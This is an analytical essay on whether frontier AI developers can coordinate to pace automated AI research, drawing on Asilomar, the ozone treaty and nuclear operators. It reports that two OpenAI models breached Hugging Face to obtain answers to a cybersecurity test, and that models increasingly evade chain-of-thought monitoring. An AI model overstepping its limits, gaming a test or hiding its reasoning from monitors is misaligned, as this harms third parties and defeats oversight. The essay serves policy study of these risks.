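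The letter also called for an international meeting, which was held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until it was over. One panel wrote long, strict rules, while the panel on animal viruses wrote a single page, from which one member dissented. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without strict rules for each type of experiment. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained negligence and liability, and one said that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the research. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it.

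Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Meant for | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
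| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or disrupting ecosystems | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Toad DNA could go into bacteria at the low level, for example, as long as the scientists used the safest bacteria available. Monkey DNA needed the moderate level because it was more likely to carry hidden viruses that infect people. A few experiments had to wait, including any with genes from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. The idea of crippling the bacteria themselves gained support during the meeting, and Sydney Brenner of Cambridge was its main advocate. Berg and colleagues expected it to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

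The participants still disagreed about how dangerous the research was. They could agree on conditions because nearly all of them accepted that the risk wasn't zero, that greater risk called for stronger precautions, and that the rules should start strict and change with the evidence.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the day after the conference ended, as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. At first they covered only research that NIH paid for, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). An agency could enforce the rules on anyone who took its money. Congress held long hearings on bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to halting the research completely, but passed none of them.

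NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. In January 1980 it eased the rules for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

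*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports no documented harm to public health from hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments. That record doesn't make the caution of 1975 a mistake, since nobody could have known the outcome then, and it isn't evidence that the guidelines prevented a disaster.

### What historians hold against Asilomar

Berg drew up the final guest list. About 90 guests were American and 60 came from twelve other countries, none of them China. During the meeting, the group Science for the People argued in a letter written by working molecular biologists that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the public had to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that this kind of self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive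 distrust." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls "Asilomar-in-memory" a myth and argues that people making decisions about gene editing should stop looking back to it.

The narrow membership may also have made the technical work worse. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that can cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little experience. The panel had studied how unlikely the standard strain of *E. coli* was to turn dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this, and scientists did not dismiss the danger until 1977. The first rules might have been looser if more people who knew about infectious disease had taken part.

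The most serious omission at Asilomar was deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, explains that the new Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with the subject, but the Soviet Union had recently started a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The historian Susan Wright is less charitable. In an email published in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a campaign newsletter, she argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude military and industrial questions. Money was another awkward subject. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. If this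 had come out, Cobb thinks, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately kept the agenda narrow because they had little time and the possible danger to health was urgent, while the other applications were speculative. Berg adds that the scientists earned the public's trust because they raised the alarm about their own work, even though doing so was somewhat against their interests. The reply is convincing about gene therapy, which was a long way off, but much weaker about weapons, because the Soviet programme already existed and the treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. Johnson reports that the NIH committee relied on the same treaty in 1982, when it voted against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. If AI developers excluded misuse in the same way, they would omit much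 of what they fear.

### The ozone layer, 1974–87

The biologists had little money at stake in 1975. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, had a great deal. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were so stable near the ground that they would drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms, and these would attack ozone, the gas that screens out most of that light:

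Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. A single atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone.

Producers objected that this was an untested theory. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It did not specify what evidence would count, so it could keep making them for years without obviously breaking its word.

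The National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays two years later. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss then fell from more than 15% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and the pressure for wider controls eased.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. At about the same time, some 150 scientists from several countries completed a joint assessment so that negotiators could work from a single account of the science. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. A limit that also bound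 its competitors would create a market for the substitutes.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and to review the evidence at least every four years. Scientists had not yet established that chlorine was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the decisive aircraft measurements were just coming in. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

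In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas made the case famous as an example of an "epistemic community," a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Haas argued that governments turn to these experts when they are unsure of their own interests. In his account, atmospheric scientists and their allies in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme pushed the United States towards strict controls, and other countries followed.

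Some of his critics think interests explain more. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that a country's position depended on how badly ozone loss would affect it and how much the controls would cost. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that the accepted facts were compatible with several policies, and that much depended on who presented them and how. The British case supports the critics. British scientists discovered the hole, but their government, which had a large CFC producer to protect, resisted deep cuts. But interests also depended on the science. DuPont had no reason to want a market for substitutes until the scientists' findings led it to expect limits on CFCs.

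### Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake, but the core was not damaged, and nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

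By the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did so because executives feared another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities and spends about two weeks on site, watching how people work, much as bank supervisors do inside banks. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private meeting, and the industry's own insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons, a practice that AI companies could copy.

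In 1987 the federal regulator closed Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the plant for years without persuading its managers to change. After the closure, it took the matter to the company's directors, and top executives left. Private criticism probably would not have been enough without the closure.

In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator had also become stricter, and it's hard to separate the two effects. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed for years.

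### Mirror life, 2024 onward

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same set. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, built entirely from reversed parts, doesn't exist. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. They thought building one would take at least another ten years. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

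Two months later, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Cobb, who was there, says participants discussed whether to ban mirror life or permit responsible research, who should decide, and how to enforce the decision. The meeting led to 27 "entreaties", one of which rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. An entreaty needed the support of only about 30 participants to be published. As of September 2025, when Cobb wrote, the mirror-life entreaty was a starting point for regulation, and the scientists' restraint was still voluntary.

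The scientists who warn against creating mirror bacteria are asking for much less than the biologists did in 1974. Researchers can keep making mirror molecules, which offer most of the foreseeable benefits, and so far hardly anyone has a business or career that depends on mirror bacteria.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Case | Who had to agree | Visible harm | Cost of restraint | Substitute | Enforcer | Rivalry |
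| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in about four countries | None | Credit, funding | Private circulation | None | Scientific |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and editors | None, but a war | Delayed credit | Private circulation | Journals | Muted by a common enemy |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories worldwide | None | Delay, new facilities | Weakened bacteria | Funders | Scientific |
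| Ozone | A few large producers, then governments | Antarctic hole | New chemicals and equipment | Yes, within years | Trade restrictions | Commercial, national |
| Nuclear operators | American nuclear utilities | Core meltdown | Inspections, repairs | Safer operation | Peers, insurer, regulator | Little |
| Mirror life | Few laboratories | None | Small so far | Mirror molecules | Possibly funders | Little so far |
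| Frontier AI | Several companies in two countries | Some incidents | Possibly leadership of the industry | For some hazards | Mostly voluntary audits | Intense |

Technical communities can agree on a danger before it causes visible harm, as physicists did in 1940 and biologists did in 1975. But restraint required fairly little sacrifice from them, and journals or funders acted as gatekeepers. Where restraint cost companies a lot of money, broad agreement came only after a hole in the ozone layer or a meltdown. Half a dozen cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern is not encouraging for AI, where restraint is expensive and the evidence so far falls short of a catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in August 2026 may turn out to be closer to the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977 than to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

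The small number of leading companies should make agreement easier, though it helps less with hazards that persist after weaker developers catch up, such as assistance with pathogens. A gatekeeper is also harder to find, because AI companies don't depend on research grants and can release a model without a journal's approval. The nearest equivalents to funders and journals are probably suppliers of chips and computing power, large customers, insurers and governments.

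For some hazards, developers have a safeguard like the biologists' weakened bacteria. A company can remove dangerous virology from the training data, or screen users' questions, and still sell nearly everything its customers want. It can't do the same with a model's ability to do AI research, because that ability is a large part of what makes the model valuable. Developers should therefore find it easier to agree about pathogens than about recursive self-improvement.

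American nuclear utilities could be frank with each other partly because they sold electricity in separate territories and didn't compete for customers. AI companies do compete, so a detailed inspection by a rival's engineers would reveal commercial secrets. An accident at one AI company could lead to strict rules for all of them, but a company might also hope to win a disgraced rival's customers.

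Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared the biologists' problem with AI safety at the time. She found both debates speculative but thought AI risk was more novel, because a new disease would still call for gloves, quarantine and hospitals, while there was no familiar response to government by machines. She also noted that AI researchers rarely led the warnings about AI, although eminent biologists had led the warnings in their own field. That difference has largely disappeared, since the heads of AI companies now give such warnings themselves. Berg's doubts about copying Asilomar are harder to answer. He believed it worked because scientists acted before opposition had hardened, and he expected similar meetings to fail on issues involving economic self-interest or clashing values.

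Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much. CFCs are a counterexample, because companies had been selling them for decades when Molina and Rowland published, and governments still phased them out. But a treaty limiting CFCs took thirteen years, and the largest producer supported limits only when it could see a way to make money from the replacement.

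## What the developers already agree on and where they differ

In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the signatories to the statement, released by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It didn't identify which capabilities were dangerous or commit the signatories to anything. Later statements are more specific, but the companies still agree much more about the danger than about how to measure it or what to do.

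### From a warning to a plan

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI asked frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and to exchange safety research and news of new risks. It compared such standards to building codes. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, though OpenAI wanted little new regulation for AI at the capability level of that time.

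Anthropic followed on 4 June 2026 with "When AI builds itself", a report in which Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, thought the report arguably more important than Anthropic's public quarrel with the government that month. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, Clark and Favaro had in mind a system that would let each developer check that its rivals had slowed down. Without one, they argued, a slowdown would help the least cautious companies catch up.

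On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies were close to automating their own research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" in order "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

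The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

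The timing had a lot to do with the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. (Axios' September article put it in August.) Two OpenAI models had carried out the breach to try to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

Two essays followed in September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers had shared safety standards. About a week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

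1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

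The steps need not come in that order. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models.

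### Agreement about the danger

Pachocki and Amodei name much the same hazards: cyberattacks, engineered diseases and systems that escape human control. Both think AI's growing part in its own development makes these hazards more urgent. Amodei, who also had the Hugging Face breach in mind, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

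The petition's signatories disagree about how dangerous the current pace is and whether pacing would help. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

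John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Staff at each company can now see what named colleagues at other companies are worried about, and those colleagues know that they can see it. But the statement contains nothing about what each company has found in its private tests.

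Outside experts share many of these worries, at least according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts recruited came from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025.

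The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would take no new precautions, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The average chances of catastrophe for four of the risks were:

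| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. With them, five did, and none fell below 5%.

The experts behind these averages disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities, two risks with no historical record to go by. They also differed on priorities. When the researchers asked them to choose three main concerns, the most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%. Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5%.

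The percentages may well be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a study, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than a million deaths. On the other hand, the experts answered before the Hugging Face breach and the rest of 2026. They said governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks.

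### No common measure of self-improvement

The petition is about automated AI research, but developers don't agree on how far it has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

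Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of models.

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Then on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major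 factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) noted in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take AI's place in the research pipeline as evidence that fully automated research is on the way. But AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up research only a little. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and agents make it ten times as fast. The project still takes 73% as long as before (the other 70%, plus 3% for the code), so research goes only 1.37 times as fast, even if AI writes nearly all the code. OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate would become bottlenecks, and that computing power might too.

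This could reconcile OpenAI's numbers with Google's, but not Google's numbers with Amodei's claim, because both concern the speed of progress itself. The companies' experiences may really differ, or one of them may be misreading its own trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, in which AI helps scientists design and train its successors. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly, and has since proposed using perplexity to define limits on capability.

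### Conditions: how safe is safe enough?

Developers agree in principle that greater capability should come only after evidence of safety. Pachocki wants to turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", but he did not say where the bars should be.

He did explain why he thinks nobody could meet a demanding one at present. He defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, and developers have two main methods for this. The first is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model may behave differently in situations that the training didn't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people, yet ignored the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second is to draw on the good examples in the text a model learned from, but hard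 training on difficult goals may then teach the model to distort those ideas to achieve its goals.

OpenAI's main check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that the check is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they write. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

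Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was blunter. Axios quotes him as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to." He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei is more hopeful and believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them well.

The developers differ more sharply on automating research. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because it expects such a system to help solve alignment. Pachocki argues that past safety advances came out of general progress, citing chain-of-thought monitoring, which depended on models that reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to get all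 the way there safely, so the two companies aren't completely opposed. But before they could sign the same list of conditions, they would have to agree on how much research an AI may do unsupervised, including safety research.

### Who should set the pace?

The developers have moved closer on who should set the rules since June 2026, when they seemed clearly to disagree. That month, the day before Anthropic called for an option to pause, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Pachocki now wants companies to slow down voluntarily at first, and auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce standards later. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and limits on speed. He has also suggested a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration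 that could stop a dangerous release, and Hassabis wants a body that reviews models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The companies' employees disagree more. Schulman wants developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now because she thinks the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI distrusts both regulation that favours incumbents and governments with access to such powerful technology. Waiting for governments also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

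Meanwhile, the developers are still racing. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the next paragraph, he writes that greatly speeding up such research may not be the right collective choice. A player in the games described earlier could face the same conflict between its own interest and the collective one.

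Amodei's emphasis has also shifted. In June, Anthropic wanted an option to pause, but by November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A company can want the option to pause and hope never to use it, but a rival could not tell from these statements what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop.

Meta's leaders disagree in public. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports, and he told the *New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values." Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, signed the petition but called pacing "heavy-handed" and warned against arbitrary thresholds. Meta had also just supported a letter in favour of open-weight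 models, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. OpenAI signed the letter later. Anthropic did not, though it says it has never called for a ban on open weights.

There is less evidence about SpaceX's AI division. Few of the signatories can have come from it, because only 18 came from outside the four largest groups. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's three steps. SpaceX also signed the White House accord. But Musk's approval is weak evidence of what the company would do, because in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and founded xAI the same year.

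### What Chinese developers and institutes have said

Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of the report's three leaders. The contributors treat crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks because these already cause harm. They class loss of control, deception and self-replication as possible catastrophes whose triggers nobody understands well enough.

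Despite this different order of priorities, the precautions they recommend for irreversible harms would be familiar to American developers: tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds fixed in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut a system down. They also want countries to produce comparable safety evaluations, check that companies keep their commitments, and share incident reports.

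The report does not establish China's negotiating position. It carries a disclaimer that it represents no individual, institution or country, and it leaves out military uses. Moonshot and Z.AI, the two Chinese developers that placed above Google in September's ranking, are not listed as contributors. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, did sign an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

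Senior scientists have been more specific. Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, and in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed several red lines. They said, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. The participants could not bind any company to these red lines. The red line on self-improvement would also need a more exact definition now that AI does so much of the work of building AI, because a person who approves an entire research programme may understand very little of what the AI agents then do.

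In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require them to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

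### Do these statements serve the companies' interests?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. He thinks Anthropic wants the government to make everyone run the tests Anthropic already runs. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a "ruse". The Next Web quotes former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's objection to the petition: "It is their company. They could just stop."

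Amodei's September essay partly supports Karpf, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Lobbying is harder to excuse. Pachocki lists outside auditors among those who could enforce safety standards, but Axios reports that the New York politician Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

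The companies have also taken steps that set back their own work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it found early signs that its new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on it further. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restrictions held back OpenAI's most capable model but did little to reduce its research overall.

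In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a delay could be a serious disadvantage in a close race. However, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had already sold its shares on 19 November, so the announcement could not lower the price it received. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September rather than contribute to the race, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

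The companies' self-interest is a better reason to doubt their remedies than their warnings. Pachocki had little to gain commercially by admitting that OpenAI's main monitoring method is getting weaker, which makes the admission more believable. A company may also profit from a rule that everyone needs, as DuPont hoped to do from limits on CFCs. The companies' promises deserve more suspicion. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, but OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, and DuPont's 1975 promise had the same weakness.

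## Setting common thresholds for hazardous capabilities

In a safety framework, a developer sets capability thresholds in advance to try to avoid the vagueness of DuPont's promise. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how AI could help bring about some harm, such as a novice using a chatbot to make a known pathogen. It works out what the chatbot would have to be able to do for the plan to succeed, and sets the threshold there. It then needs a test for that ability and a safeguard to apply if a model has it, such as a filter that blocks answers about the pathogen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower alert threshold, so that the company knows when a model might reach the real one before the next round of tests. Once a model reaches the real threshold, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable,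 before the model is released. At OpenAI, an internal group reads separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and advises the company's leaders on whether to go ahead. Both companies set their own thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results.

### What four developers have written down

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 2026. Meta's entry in the table comes from its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025.

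| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds"; higher level: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | None | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" |
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices; Critical: help an expert create a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | High: automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets"; Critical: break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
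| Google | Help for people with low to medium resources, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Help with major attacks, with the same scale of harm | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; higher level: automate any of its AI research teams at similar cost |
| Meta | "Uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | "Uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | None |

The safeguards differ too. OpenAI requires them before release for a model that reaches its High level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its top level if it could not reduce the risk. Meta's word "uniquely" could also exempt a model that offers only what people can already get elsewhere.

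The lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google match most closely, since all three describe real help for people of modest skill. The companies differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic once listed them as a concern but wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and in February 2026 it dropped the category. Its generally available models nevertheless block most cyber work, and security professionals can apply for three tiers of wider access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

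### Why outsiders cannot compare or audit them

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) argues that these differences make it easy to weaken safety without appearing to. If nobody can tell whether two thresholds are equally strict, a company can release a model faster than its rivals and still say it keeps similar commitments. The rivals then feel pressure to follow.

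Common thresholds are hard to set partly because companies define their own differently. OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, while Google bases its threshold on the harm that would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's, even if both companies applied their rules correctly. Companies also rely on private tests, so outsiders often can't repeat the measurements.

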